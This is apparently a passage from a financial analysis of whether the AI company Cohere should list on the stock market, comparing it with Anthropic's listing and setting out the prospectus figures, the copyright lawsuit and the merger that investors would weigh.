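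Anthropic's debut also gives investors an unfavorable benchmark for Cohere. At Anthropic's multiple of just under 15 times sales, Cohere's business would be worth about $5.8 billion. With $5 billion of new cash, the whole company would be worth roughly $11 billion, less than half its post-money valuation. The Canadian government's C$1.6 billion stake would then be worth about C$690 million. Stock market investors might well pay a higher multiple of sales for Cohere than for Anthropic, as private investors did, but Cohere wouldn't know until it tried to list.

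Listing below the last private price would also leave employees with shares worth less than they had been told. Late investors sometimes negotiate the right to extra shares if this happens, which reduces everyone else's percentage of the company. Critics of the deal complained that its terms were opaque, and those terms could include such a clause, so they matter to anyone who might buy shares later.

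Cohere has little need to raise money on the stock market for now. Its costs beyond the cost of sales could reach about $945 million a year if the jobs and computing it has promised Canada are added to the 2024 level. Sales of $400 million would produce $280 million in gross profit, leaving a shortfall of $665 million a year. The $5 billion would cover that for more than seven years. Training a frontier model could cost far more, but even if the $945 million doubled, the money would last about three years.

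Cohere still has good reasons to list eventually. Trinh reports that it has more than 60 investors, and venture funds have to return money to their own backers at some point. Listed shares are easier to use for buying other companies, and by Rieger's count Cohere has agreed on or announced four acquisitions in 2026, all in Europe. Published accounts could also help with cautious customers, such as a bank that plans to rely on North for ten years and wants to know whether Cohere will still be in business.

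Stock markets entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent high, the day after Anthropic's debut. Analysts thought many traders had sold other technology shares to buy Anthropic's, and investors were also worried about inflation and heavy spending on AI infrastructure. If OpenAI lists as well, Cohere will have to compete with two much larger companies for the same investors' money. Cohere could wait for a calmer market, but a long slump could also make its next private funding round harder.

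The Aleph Alpha merger is another reason to wait. A company that lists during a large acquisition often has to include the other company's audited accounts and show the results of the two as if they had already merged. Once the merger is complete, Cohere can present one set of results and show whether the German business has started to sell more.

The conditions attached to Canada's money don't prevent a listing. A company incorporated and headquartered in Canada can sell shares in New York, as the e-commerce company Shopify does. But if sales were disappointing, new shareholders would probably want Cohere to cut jobs and delay buying computers, which is the opposite of what it has promised Ottawa it will do until 2030.

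#### The publishers' copyright suit

Cohere also has a lawsuit to explain to investors. In February 2025 a group of news and magazine publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic, Forbes and the Toronto Star, sued it in a federal court in New York. They accuse Cohere of copying their articles to train its models and of giving users whole articles or summaries that replace them. They also say it attributes invented articles to them, which would infringe their trademarks. Cohere has called the suit misguided. In November 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the claims that Cohere had challenged, which allows them to proceed but doesn't decide who is right.

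The publishers listed about 4,000 articles. US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate, so the total could be from $3 million to $600 million. Even the maximum would be only an eighth of the new funding round, so the damages alone are unlikely to threaten Cohere.

A ruling that restricts what Cohere's models may do could cost Cohere more. The case concerns retrieval as well as training, and retrieval is central to Cohere's products. Most of its customers search their own documents, and the publishers have no claim to those. But if a court ordered Cohere to withdraw a model because of its training data, the company would have to replace copies on machines it doesn't control. Settling before the listing would let Cohere quantify the risk.

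Cohere seems better off waiting to list for now. It has money for several years, and it would probably have to accept a lower price on the stock market. That could change quickly if sales grew faster after the merger, or if investors lost interest in private AI companies before Cohere finished raising its C$7 billion.

### What a prospectus would have to show

Anthropic's prospectus shows how much a listing can reveal. According to Sacra's summary, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the past year, and together they brought in 74% of revenue. The five largest customers brought in about 25%, and none brought in more than 10%. Net retention was about 900%. Of these measures, Cohere has published only a customer count, and it hasn't defined "customer".

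Cohere's remaining performance obligations would be especially informative. Anthropic had $13.8 billion of these at the end of September, only about 17% of its run-rate revenue, because most of its customers pay by use. Cohere's share should be much higher if most of its revenue comes from long contracts. If private deployments make up 85% of its $398 million of ARR and their contracts have an average of 18 months left, the obligations should come to about $500 million. A figure below $200 million would mean that customers can leave much sooner than Cohere has suggested.

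First-quarter revenue for 2026 would be the best test of the $240 million. If the contracts behind that figure were already live at the start of January, they should have produced about $60 million by the end of March. Large licence fees recognised upfront could distort the quarterly figure, so it is best read alongside the company's explanation of when it counts revenue.

| Claim in the memo | What to look for | Result that would support it | Result that would undercut it |
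|---|---|---|---|
| ARR of about $240m for 2025 | Definition of ARR, revenue by quarter | At least $60m of revenue in early 2026 | Well under $110m of revenue in 2025, or far less than $60m in early 2026 |
| Beat the $200m target | Any change in how Cohere calculated the figure | Same method for target and result | A new definition that added $40m or more |
| Growth above 50% a quarter | Revenue and ARR for each quarter of 2025 | The measure Cohere meant grew by half every quarter | Only an average, or only one unusually good quarter, passes 50% |
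| Gross margin of about 70% | What Cohere includes in cost of revenue | About 70% with support and installation staff included | A much lower margin once those costs are in |
| Margin up 25 basis points | 2024 and 2025 margins under one method | A similar or slightly higher margin in 2025 | A fall, or a change in classification that explains the rise |
| Mostly software revenue | Sales of software, services and computing | Services are a small share | Installation and consulting bring in much of the revenue |
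| Capital-efficient model | Cash flow and operating loss | Cohere used far less cash in 2025 than the $447m of 2024 | It used as much or more |
| Insulated from AI excesses | Computing contracts and leases at the end of 2025 | Short contracts, small beside a year's sales | Fixed payments worth several years of sales |
| Demand from regulated sectors | Retention, large customers, sales to shareholders | Banks and governments renew and spend more | A few investors and suppliers provide most of the sales |

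The operating loss is worth checking before the net loss. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Such losses grow when a company becomes more valuable, and they use no cash. Cohere could report something similar if it has issued such instruments.

The longer Cohere waits to list, the less its prospectus is likely to include about 2025. US rules let a company with less than about $1.2 billion in annual revenue list with only two years of audited accounts. If Cohere filed in the spring of 2027, it could start with 2025 and leave out 2024, and nobody could check the 25 basis points. If it waited until late 2028, when its sales might be high enough to justify its valuation, it could start with 2026 and never publish audited accounts for the year the memo describes.
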